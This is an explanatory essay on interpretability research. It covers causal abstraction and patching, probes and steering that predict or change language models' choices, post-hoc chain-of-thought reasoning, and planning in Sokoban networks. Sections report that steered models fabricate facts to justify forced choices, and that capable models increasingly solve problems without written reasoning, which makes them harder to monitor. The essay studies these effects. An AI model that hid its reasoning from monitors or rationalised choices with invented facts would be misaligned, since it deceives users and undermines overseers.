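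Suppose a choice procedure passes through three states: "a scores 2", "b scores 1" and "choose a". A rock warming in the sun has a different temperature at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02. If we match these three temperatures with the three states, the rock has carried out the procedure and chosen a. Searle's example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar. If a rock can carry out a choice procedure, saying that a network does tells us little.

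David Chalmers replied that the system must have a separate part for each part of the computation, and that these parts must affect one another in the corresponding way. One part must hold the score of a and another the score of b, and the system must be one that would have chosen b if b had scored 3. The rock fails this test because the matching covers only what happened, not what the rock would have done if b had scored higher.

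*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this idea more precise and applies it to neural networks, where researchers can change any part and observe what happens.

### Patching a choice

An algorithm for choosing between a and b might have three variables: the score of a, the score of b, and the choice, which is the option with the higher score. On one menu the algorithm scores a at 3 and b at 5, so it returns b. On another menu it scores a at 7 and b at 8, so it again returns b. If we run it on the first menu but replace the score of a with the 7 from the second, it compares 7 with 5 and returns a.

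Patching does the same thing to a network. A researcher runs the network on the second menu and records the activations that she thinks hold the score of a. She then runs it on the first menu, replaces the same activations with the recorded ones, and lets the run finish. If she is right about what the activations hold, the network will now return a. Copying a finished answer could not produce this result, because the network returned b on both menus before patching. In a network that stores one answer per menu, activating the second menu's unit instead of the first's would produce b again.

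One successful patch could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The percentage of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction is called interchange intervention accuracy.

Causal abstraction is the general relation that these tests look for. It requires one translation, τ, from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables, and another, ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

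τ(the network's run under i) = the algorithm's run under ω(i).

Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating the change first and then making it in the algorithm.

The translation is necessary because a network may spread a score across several units. Suppose a network has two units, u, which holds the sum of the scores of a and b, and v, which holds the score of a minus the score of b. The network returns a when v is positive and b when v is negative. Neither unit holds the score of a, but (u + v)/2 equals the score of a and (u − v)/2 equals the score of b. To patch the score of a, the researcher converts u and v into the two scores, replaces the score of a, and converts the scores back into u and v.

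| Run | u | v | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First menu (scores 3 and 5) | 8 | −2 | b |
| Second menu (scores 7 and 8) | 15 | −1 | b |
| First menu with u from the second | 15 | −2 | b |
| First menu with v from the second | 8 | −1 | b |
| First menu with the score of a from the second | 12 | 2 | a |

Someone who patched one unit at a time would completely miss the score of a. Geiger and colleagues describe a real case in a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both pairs match or neither does). The suspected algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find this algorithm in any set of individual units, but found it after rotating the activations, which is a linear translation like the one above.

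More than one algorithm can pass the test. The network with units u and v also matches an algorithm that calculates only the difference between the options, without scoring either one separately. In that algorithm, copying the difference from the second menu should leave the choice at b, as it does in the fourth row of the table. Patching can therefore support the claim that a network carries out a certain procedure without ruling out other descriptions.

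### Any network can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation to be linear, or even simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, the relation holds between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
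- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the layers of the network in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, and so gives the same answers as the algorithm.

If a network picks the cheapest hotel, the theorem implies that it matches every algorithm for picking the cheapest that is small enough to fit. One of these algorithms might score the hotels and compare the scores, while another might store an answer for each menu. Because of the theorem's last assumption, it does not imply that the network also runs an algorithm for picking the most expensive hotel.

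The theorem holds because an unrestricted translation can carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network calculates no scores. Each input produces distinct activations, so the translation can in effect identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. When a researcher replaces the score of a, the translation can calculate what the algorithm would now choose and find activations that make the rest of the network output that choice.

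Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer could learn such translations in practice. They compared three kinds: one that used individual units as they were, a linear one, and a non-linear one that was itself a neural network. Their first test used a small network that solved the task with two pairs of objects more than 99% of the time. Under linear translations, the network matched the suspected algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but under non-linear translations the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Under the most complex translation, even an untrained network with random weights matched the algorithm more than 80% of the time.

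They also used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records whether the giver is named first or second, and the algorithm returns the other name. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With non-linear translations, the algorithm matched models of every size, and the match was 100% in models with random weights.

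These random models did not solve the task, which violates the theorem's fifth assumption, but they still matched the algorithm. Therefore, if the translation is powerful enough to carry out a procedure itself, a perfect patching score is no evidence that the network carries it out.

Linear translations gave more plausible results. In the largest Pythia model, the linear match improved during training roughly as the model's own performance did, and came close to perfect only at the end. The best non-linear translation was nearly perfect throughout, although the model did not begin to master the task until about step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear translations seem closer to how the model works, but say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests they too can learn part of the task.

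This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear translations, they may miss information that the network stores in another way, but if they allow any translation, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have developed non-linear storage, but Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a variable of this kind non-linearly.

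The translations had limits. With all three kinds of translation, an algorithm for the two-pairs task that copied the first object and then calculated the answer matched the network no more than about half the time, which is as well as guessing would do on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a translation network that was too small. In another experiment with the language models, a translation trained on some names matched poorly when tested on others.

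### What a good translation should predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the broad definition. Even a very complicated translation shows how to control a network by changing the algorithm's variables one at a time, and they think this is enough for the network to implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. They add that a true claim of this kind may explain very little.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an unusual circuit for the two-pairs task. It checks whether the first pair matches and separately calculates the final answer from all four objects. It never checks the second pair, although that result follows from the other two. A suitable translation turns this circuit into the algorithm that checks both pairs, but changing the result for the first pair in that algorithm corresponds to rewiring another part of the circuit. Many people would deny that the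 circuit runs the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this reluctance comes from a sense of what makes a good explanation.

In their view, a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. People normally see only a sample of a system's behaviour, but often want to know how it will behave after further training or on a task with no precise boundaries. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If she does so by checking each pair and comparing the results, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with arrows. If she fails, she has probably learned something narrower.

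The same test works inside a network. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear translations to find variables inside language models. These variables helped predict whether the models would succeed on variations of a task. In one example, the task was to judge whether a price lies between two amounts, and the variation changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The models tended to succeed when they had correctly fitted the new input into the existing algorithm.

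Geiger and colleagues also write that Sutter and colleagues found the necessary translations strikingly hard to learn. This is true of the algorithm that stayed near 50%, but not of the random language models, where the match was perfect. The failure on new names supports Geiger and colleagues' position better, because a translation that has to be learned separately for each name gives no guidance about the next one.

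The two hotel programs always give the same outputs, so predicting outputs would not distinguish them, but predicting the effects of patches could. A researcher could fit a simple translation on some menus and then copy the score of *a* on menus of hotels she had not used before. The translation should keep working with the scoring program, because the program calculates every score the same way. With the table, what she learned from one row would not help her work out what to change in another.

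Prediction therefore restores a difference between comparing options and looking up an answer, but only as a matter of degree. Translations vary in simplicity and in how many new cases they work for, and nobody has established how simple or general a translation must be. Someone who thinks that a network either compares its options or does not may find this unsatisfying, especially since Geiger and colleagues make good explanation depend partly on what people want to know. But people's interests determine only which predictions they try to make, while whether a translation that worked for old hotels also works for new ones depends on the network.

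Richens and colleagues raise a different objection to evidence from interventions. A network that acts appropriately whenever researchers alter its internal picture of the world is already performing well across many altered worlds, and an earlier theorem implies that any system that can do this has a causal model. They argue that a test risks circularity if it assumes such performance in order to show that the network has a model. The risk is smaller when an experiment could have either result, for example when copying the score of a might leave the choice at b.

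Researchers can also test how much of the calculation the translation performs by repeating the experiment on a copy of the network with random weights. If the same kind of translation finds the score of a there too, the translation has probably calculated the score itself.

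## Where and when does a trained network settle on an option?

A language model sends each token of a text through its layers in order. At each layer, attention can bring in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. Finding when the model settles on an option therefore means identifying both a token and a layer. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, it also matters whether the choice comes before the reasoning or results from it.

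In the models they have examined, researchers can often predict the choice from activations before the model states it, and sometimes before it has written any reasoning. It is harder to establish whether the model has already chosen by then.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict something from a network's activations. Suppose she wants to predict whether a model will use a tool, such as a search engine. She records the activations at one layer and one token for many prompts, notes whether the model used a tool each time, and fits the formula

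p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability of tool use. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the activation averages (3, 5) when the model uses a tool and (1, 5) when it doesn't, a probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −4 gives p = 0.88 at the first average and p = 0.12 at the second.

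Researchers often measure a probe's success by its AUC. If we pick at random one prompt where the model used a tool and one where it didn't, the AUC is the probability that the probe gives the first a higher score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

Steering uses the same recordings to change what the model does. The researcher subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, v, which is (2, 0) in the example. While the model runs, she replaces its activation h with

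h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the push. At a strength of 1, the activation (1, 5) becomes (3, 5), and a negative strength pushes the other way.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the choice. But the network may not use that information, or the probe may be detecting something correlated with the choice. For example, if a model tends to use tools on hard questions, a probe that detects difficulty will predict tool use even if the model has not yet decided whether to use a tool.

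Successful steering shows that changing the activations along this direction can change the choice, but the direction may not represent the choice itself. For example, steering could make the question seem harder, which could also lead the model to use a tool. Strong steering may also create activations that no real text would produce.

### The option first, then its letter

Answering a multiple-choice question requires finding the right option and then giving its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for these two steps in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. Their prompts listed four lettered options on separate lines and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token would be a letter. They trained probes on 90% of 2,365 school science questions and tested them on the rest.

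One probe used the activation at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was right. It did poorly in early layers and well from the middle layers onwards. When applied without retraining to 100 easy questions, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?", it gave the right option the highest score every time in the middle and late layers. The models therefore seem to evaluate each option as they reach it. The score for the first option can't reflect a comparison with the other three, because the model has not yet processed them.

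A second probe predicted which of the four options the network would choose. It succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in late layers at "Answer: (".

In an ordinary list the third option is always C, so this probe could be detecting either the winning option's position or its letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters without moving the texts or retraining the probe, so the third option might now be labelled A. At the line break after the last option, the probe still identified the winning option's position but not its new letter. Just before the answer, in late layers, it identified the new letter but no longer the position. This suggests that the models first represent which option has won and only later which letter to give.

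These probes may detect the model's knowledge of the right answer instead of its choice, since the two coincide whenever the model answers correctly. Wong and colleagues therefore used patching to test whether the signals affect the answer. They measured the effect by

(patched logit − changed logit) / (original logit − changed logit),

where each logit is that of the original answer. If it is 10 for the original prompt, 2 for a changed prompt and 8 after patching, the patch has restored 75% of the difference.

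Suppose the correct answer, "white", has the letter A in the original prompt but swaps letters with "grey" in the changed prompt. The researchers copied only the first probe's reading from one prompt to the other. They matched the options either by text, so white's reading went to white, or by letter, so it went to grey, which now had the letter A. The table gives the share of the difference that each patch restored.

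| Model | What the two options swapped | Matched by text | Matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Letters | −1% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Texts | −28% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | Texts | 0% | 38% |

Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the reading is tied to an option's letter. But matching by text was unlikely to change the answer, because white is correct in both prompts and should have a similar reading in each. Matching by letter gives an incorrect option the reading of a correct one, and the answer moves towards the incorrect option. The simplest interpretation is that the models use these evaluations to choose.

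Patching the second probe's signal, by contrast, had a large effect only at the opening bracket just before the letter. It had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, even though the probe could identify the winner there. This may be because the model can work out the winner again from the evaluations after each option, so changing one record of the result makes little difference.

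### A signal that barely moves the choice

Information can also be easy to find in activations without having much influence on the choice. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) studies how Gemma 2 9B trades points against described pain and pleasure, using a game from Keeling et al. (2024). The model must pick 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. The goal is to score as many as possible. Some prompts add that picking 3 brings a moment of pain, and others that picking 2 brings a moment of pleasure. The prompt gives the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" upwards.

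| What the prompt adds | Valid answers | Picked 2 | Picked 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Pain for picking 3, as a number | 498 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain for picking 3, in words | 399 | 393 | 2 |
| Pleasure for picking 2, as a number | 497 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure for picking 2, in words | 400 | 1 | 397 |

Bianco and Shiller's probes distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first two layers. This is weak evidence of anything beyond vocabulary, because checking for the word "pain" would work equally well. Their comparison classifier, based on word counts, reached an AUC of only 0.741, but that must understate how well vocabulary alone can separate the prompts. Bianco and Shiller also tested the probes on the same prompts used to train them.

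Probes could also estimate the intensity. At the best locations, their estimates accounted for 81% of the variation in pain and 87% in pleasure. But the model almost always avoided pain, whatever its intensity, so its choices hardly reflected the intensity.

Bianco and Shiller then steered the model along the direction from pain to pleasure and measured how far the logit for "2" exceeded the logit for "3". The average lead was 1.25. Pushes of up to 2 units had almost no effect. At layer 15, a push of 200 units towards pleasure raised the lead to 2.19, and an equal push towards pain lowered it to −0.31, which put "3" slightly ahead. At layer 13 the effect was reversed, and pushing towards pleasure favoured "3". Steering the attention output at layer 14 had the largest effect, raising the lead by up to 2.00 and lowering it by up to 2.19.

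As a check, they pushed the same layer-15 activations along a direction calculated from the weights that produce the two logits. A push of 200 units raised the lead by about 50, so pushing these activations can have a large effect, although pushing them along the pain–pleasure direction did not.

Other interventions had even smaller effects. Replacing the activation at layer 15 with the average for pain prompts or for pleasure prompts left the lead unchanged, and removing the pain–pleasure component lowered it by 0.125. The researchers examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so later layers could have recovered the information from earlier tokens.

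The design of the game may also explain the weak effect. Pain for picking 3 and pleasure for picking 2 are both reasons to pick 2, so the direction that separates pain from pleasure doesn't necessarily separate picking 2 from picking 3.

### Choices that are predictable before the reasoning

Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning produces the choice, the choice should be hard to predict with a probe from activations recorded before the reasoning starts.

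Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested when two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to use a tool. The prompts came from two collections, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first word of reasoning, the best probes for this decision had an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

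In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained probes on 500 questions of each kind and tested them on another 500. They randomised whether "yes" was option A or B, so a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter. The table shows averages over the five models.

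| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 78% | 80% |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.996 | 86% | 86% |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 72% | 82% |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | 69% | 78% |

The probes did best on the two tasks where reasoning hardly improved accuracy, and worst on logical deduction, where it helped considerably. We would expect this if models reach easy answers while processing the question and work out harder ones as they write.

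Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis on questions the models had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sport, where 52% changed. So for most of these questions, the models could reach the same answer without their written reasoning.

A probe may predict a model's answer before the model has chosen it. In one of the anachronism questions, a soldier speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model may represent the phone as out of place as soon as it processes the sentence, and a probe that detects this will predict "yes". When Cox and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words from the models' vocabularies, they found general terms such as "impossible". They suggest that the probes detect concepts like implausibility, which determine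 the answer in context, rather than a stored answer.

The tool experiments have a similar problem. Esakkiraja and colleagues combined a set of BFCL prompts whose tools don't match the request with a set that includes a suitable tool. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools. A probe that detected whether a suitable tool was available would predict most of the models' choices, even if the models had not yet made them. Prompts on which a model sometimes calls a tool and sometimes doesn't would be a better test, because the prompt alone could not predict the choice.

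### Pushing a model towards the other choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues also used steering to add tool calls that the models would not have made and to remove calls that they would have made. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 100 choices that changed. The numbers in brackets are the steering strengths for GLM on BFCL, where the activations were much larger.

| Model | Strength | When2Call, call removed | When2Call, call added | BFCL, call removed | BFCL, call added |
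|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 26 | 38 | 12 | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12 | 49 | 62 | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 12 | 18 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 4 (10) | 10 | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 8 (20) | 9 | 13 | 27 | 52 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 12 (30) | 11 | 21 | 58 | 79 |

With reasoning off, weaker pushes on Qwen added a call in 9% to 18% of cases and removed one in as few as 2%. Several results fall below the 7% to 79% range given in the paper's abstract. The 49% for Qwen is also slightly uncertain, because another count in the paper gives 45 changed choices out of 100.

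As a control, the researchers steered the models by a similar amount along an unrelated direction, one that separates true from false statements in logic puzzles. No choices changed, so it is unlikely that any large disturbance would have had the same effect. Cox and colleagues used random directions instead. These changed some answers, but fewer than the probe's direction did. With strong random pushes, the proportion of changed answers tended to level off at around half, as it would if the models had started guessing.

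The pushes are also very large compared with the natural differences between prompts. A strength of 1 would move the average activation for prompts without a tool call to the average for prompts with one. The weakest push had a strength of 4, yet it changed at most 16% of Qwen's choices. If this direction mainly determined the choice, a much smaller push should have been enough. Other parts of the activations probably matter too, and the strongest pushes may produce states that never occur naturally.

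Both teams calculated their directions from activations recorded before the reasoning, but kept applying the push while the model wrote. The push could have changed the reasoning or acted directly on the final answer, so these experiments don't show that the state before the reasoning determines the choice. A better test would apply the push only before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues suggest a related experiment that stops the push just before the final answer.

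They also tried steering one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and found almost no effect compared with random directions. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer as they write. But Esakkiraja and colleagues successfully steered two other reasoning models. They had left out GPT-OSS because it sends each token through only some of its parts, which they thought required a different steering technique. The failure may therefore reflect the model's design or the task rather than a general difference between reasoning models and others.

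### Reasoning that follows the push

When steering changed a choice, the written reasoning often changed to support the new choice. In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asks Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen normally explains that it can't play the song. After steering, it notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, concludes that the user must want to use it, and sets the volume to 100.

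Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into six categories. The table combines both steered models and both collections, and includes only responses where steering changed the choice and the two judges agreed on the category.

| How the reasoning changed | Call added | Call removed |
|---|---|---|
| It invented facts, values or intentions | 108 | 4 |
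| It mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| It wavered between the two actions | 4 | 32 |
| It hedged or reconsidered at length | 0 | 29 |
| It argued smoothly for the new action | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

Invented facts were common only when steering added a tool call. This is probably because a model has to fill in a tool's inputs to call it, so it has to make up any that the prompt doesn't supply. Declining to use a tool requires no inputs.

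Cox and colleagues also found that models made up facts. After they pushed a model towards answering "yes" to a question about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

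Cox and colleagues argue that such contradictions count against the idea that steering works by changing the written reasoning, but acknowledge that a direct push on the final answer would produce the same result. They also argue that well-constructed fabrications show that the models could still reason. But in a sample of 200 steered responses, a language model judged that 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, 47 had only the false premises, and 40 had only the invalid conclusion. It mistakenly classified the other 5 as sound. In many cases, the push seems to have damaged the reasoning as well as changed the answer.

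These experiments show that models can write reasons for a choice that researchers forced on them, but not how often models justify choices this way when nobody interferes. Whether a model's account of its reasons can be accurate is a separate question.

### Early leanings can change

If a model had fully committed to an answer before reasoning, the content of the reasoning should not affect that answer. Cox and colleagues tested this by making small changes to a model's correct reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it.

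| Task | Answers changed when the reasoning was removed | Answers changed when it was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 6% | 32% |

These are again averages over five models. In the anachronism task, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, yet misleading reasoning changed the answer about two thirds of the time. In the social task, the probes predicted the answer equally well, but misleading reasoning changed it much less often.

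The tool experiments also suggest that some leanings change. Probes became noticeably less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning and recovered to nearly 100% by the end. They predicted the same choice before the reasoning as at the end more than 80% of the time. In some of the remaining cases the model's leaning may have changed, although the earlier prediction could also have been wrong.

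A smaller network gives a clearer view of how a leaning develops. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on a task that neuroscientists use with monkeys. The input is a cloud of dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest jump at random. At each step the network can answer "left", answer "right" or wait, and it receives a reward for a correct answer. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries information from one step to the next, so it can accumulate evidence.

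The researchers trained a probe on one network's 128 recurrent units, using only the moment at which it answered. They then applied the probe to every earlier step. Its reading was

DV = log [P(right)/P(left)] = β₀ + β₁r₁(t) + β₂r₂(t) + … + β₁₂₈r₁₂₈(t),

where each r(t) is the activity of one unit at time t and the βs are fixed weights. A positive reading favours "right" and a negative one favours "left".

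On some trials the reading clearly favoured one direction before the network answered with the other. To avoid counting random fluctuations, the researchers counted a reversal only if the reading had moved at least 10 units from its usual starting level of 2.2, towards the direction the network did not finally choose, and stayed there for at least four steps in a row. Reversals were more common when fewer dots moved together. They also corrected a mistake more often than they introduced one, which suggests that the network was responding to new evidence. Researchers have found the same two patterns in recordings from monkeys' brains.

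A reading of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, but this does not mean that the network was almost certain. The researchers trained the probe only on activity at the moment of answering, so its odds may be wrong at earlier times. If the network answers only when its accumulated evidence reaches a threshold, as the activity of many of its units suggested, even a strong reading before that point shows only that the network is leaning towards an option, not that it has decided.

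Wispinski and colleagues also trained networks to answer by moving a simulated arm towards one of two targets. Both the networks and 13 human volunteers sometimes started towards one target and switched to the other on the way. These switches were again more common on hard trials. They also usually corrected mistakes, although the evidence for this was much weaker in the networks than in the people.

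Networks without recurrent connections also performed the task well, and their speed and accuracy varied with difficulty in a similar way. Their activity suggested that they used a different method, responding as soon as a single strong burst of motion appeared. Such a network has no accumulated leaning to reverse. The researchers could not have discovered this difference from speed and accuracy alone.

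### Reasoning that models do not write down

The language models in these experiments were small, and the most capable models can do much more without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, measured this with mathematics problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

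AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as part of a wider decline in people's ability to follow what models are doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and also linked the decline in written reasoning to the models' design, training methods and the pressure to save computation.

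A model that solves a hard problem without writing anything must do the work in its activations, so a missing or very short chain of thought is no evidence that the model answered without working through the problem. But a model that can solve a problem without written steps may still rely on them when it has them. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, misleading reasoning changed many answers that the models could have reached without a chain of thought.

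## Do trained networks compare what their options would lead to?

A network can settle on an option without representing what would follow from it. The AI theorist Gary Drescher uses the term "choice machine" for a system that selects an action by comparing what would follow from each one. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he describes an agent in a simulated world with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The agent predicts that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left. It gives the fruit a positive value and the fall a negative one, so it moves right. Its prediction about moving left is part of the reason it doesn't move left.

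In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with the magazine Reason, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes Drescher's contrasting case, the situation-action machine, which follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Dennett compares it to a person who consults a list in their wallet for important decisions without knowing the reasons behind its answers. A machine with the rule "if there is fruit on the right, go right" would move exactly as Drescher's agent does.

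As with the two hotel programs that give identical answers, evidence of comparison has to come from inside the machine. A researcher should be able to find predictions about both the option the machine takes and the one it rejects, and changing the prediction about the rejected option should be able to change the choice. If she replaced "moving left leads to a cliff" with "moving left leads to more fruit", without altering the machine's representation of the scene, a choice machine could turn left. It should also turn left if she kept its predictions the same but assigned falling a higher value than fruit.

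### What competence implies

A choice machine needs predictions to compare. Richens and colleagues proved that any policy competent at enough multi-step goals encodes such predictions. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot will look for the engineer if a repair is unlikely to succeed, so its first move carries information about how likely a repair is to succeed.

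The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The robot must have at least two possible actions, observe the full state of its environment, and always respond the same way to the same history and goal. It must also reach a minimum success rate on every goal of up to a certain number of steps, although the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from systems that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

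A competent system may still have little information about rare dangers. Suppose its goals have up to 101 steps and it is at least half as successful as the best possible policy. By the theorem's error formula, an estimate of a 1% probability could be wrong by as much as 2 percentage points, so the policy might not reveal whether a cliff edge crumbles one time in a hundred or never.

The theorem does not cover Drescher's example, because the fruit and the cliff are both only one step away. Where it does apply, it does not show whether a system uses the predictions its policy encodes.

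### Plans in a box-pushing game

The most detailed evidence that a trained network uses such predictions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used boards of 8 by 8 squares with four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

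Their network, called a DRC, is recurrent. It has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The network was trained by model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards by trial and error, without a built-in simulator of the game or a search program.

Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained two kinds of probe to make predictions about each square. One predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if at all in either case. They got the correct answers by letting the network finish each puzzle and recording what it did.

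To make a prediction about a square, the probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for it. They did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict its own moves. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The arrows also changed from tick to tick. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles, a longer route replaced a direct but blocked one. In others, the network switched a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as evaluation, but their evidence for this is individual examples.

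Extra time improved the network's plans. When the researchers kept the player still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, the network gained 15 additional ticks, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks. A search can use extra time to extend or repair a route, but extra time doesn't help with looking up a rule. The training results also fit search, because the network began to solve more puzzles with extra time only once the probes could read its planned moves well.

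To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at each square of the short route, and the direction for the first step along the long route at that route's start. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route, with results for random directions of similar size for comparison.

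| Route changed | Direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | From the probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| The player's | Random | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| A box's | From the probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| A box's | Random | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The researchers supplied only the first step of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans, but weaker evidence that it compares routes, because the researchers marked one route as closed. A test of comparison would leave both routes open and change only how good one appeared.

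### How one route beats another

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the plans of another DRC network trained on Sokoban to individual weights. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square of the board. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold planned moves. For example, a high number for a square in a "push right" channel means that the player will push a box to the right when it reaches that square.

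When the researchers erased what these 59 planning channels had stored from earlier moves, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 of the planning channels at random reduced it by 41.3%. The number of channels erased therefore does not fully explain the difference.

The network extends its routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. One kernel spreads activity in a "push right" channel to the next square on the right, which is where the box would be after the push. The weights therefore contain part of a model of the game, although nobody supplied one. Other kernels make a route turn, but they are weaker than the ones that continue it straight ahead, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

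Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the channels. The kernels carry these back along the route and cancel it, so another route can replace it. This is the closest thing in the network to Drescher's cliff, since a push loses support because of where it would lead several moves later.

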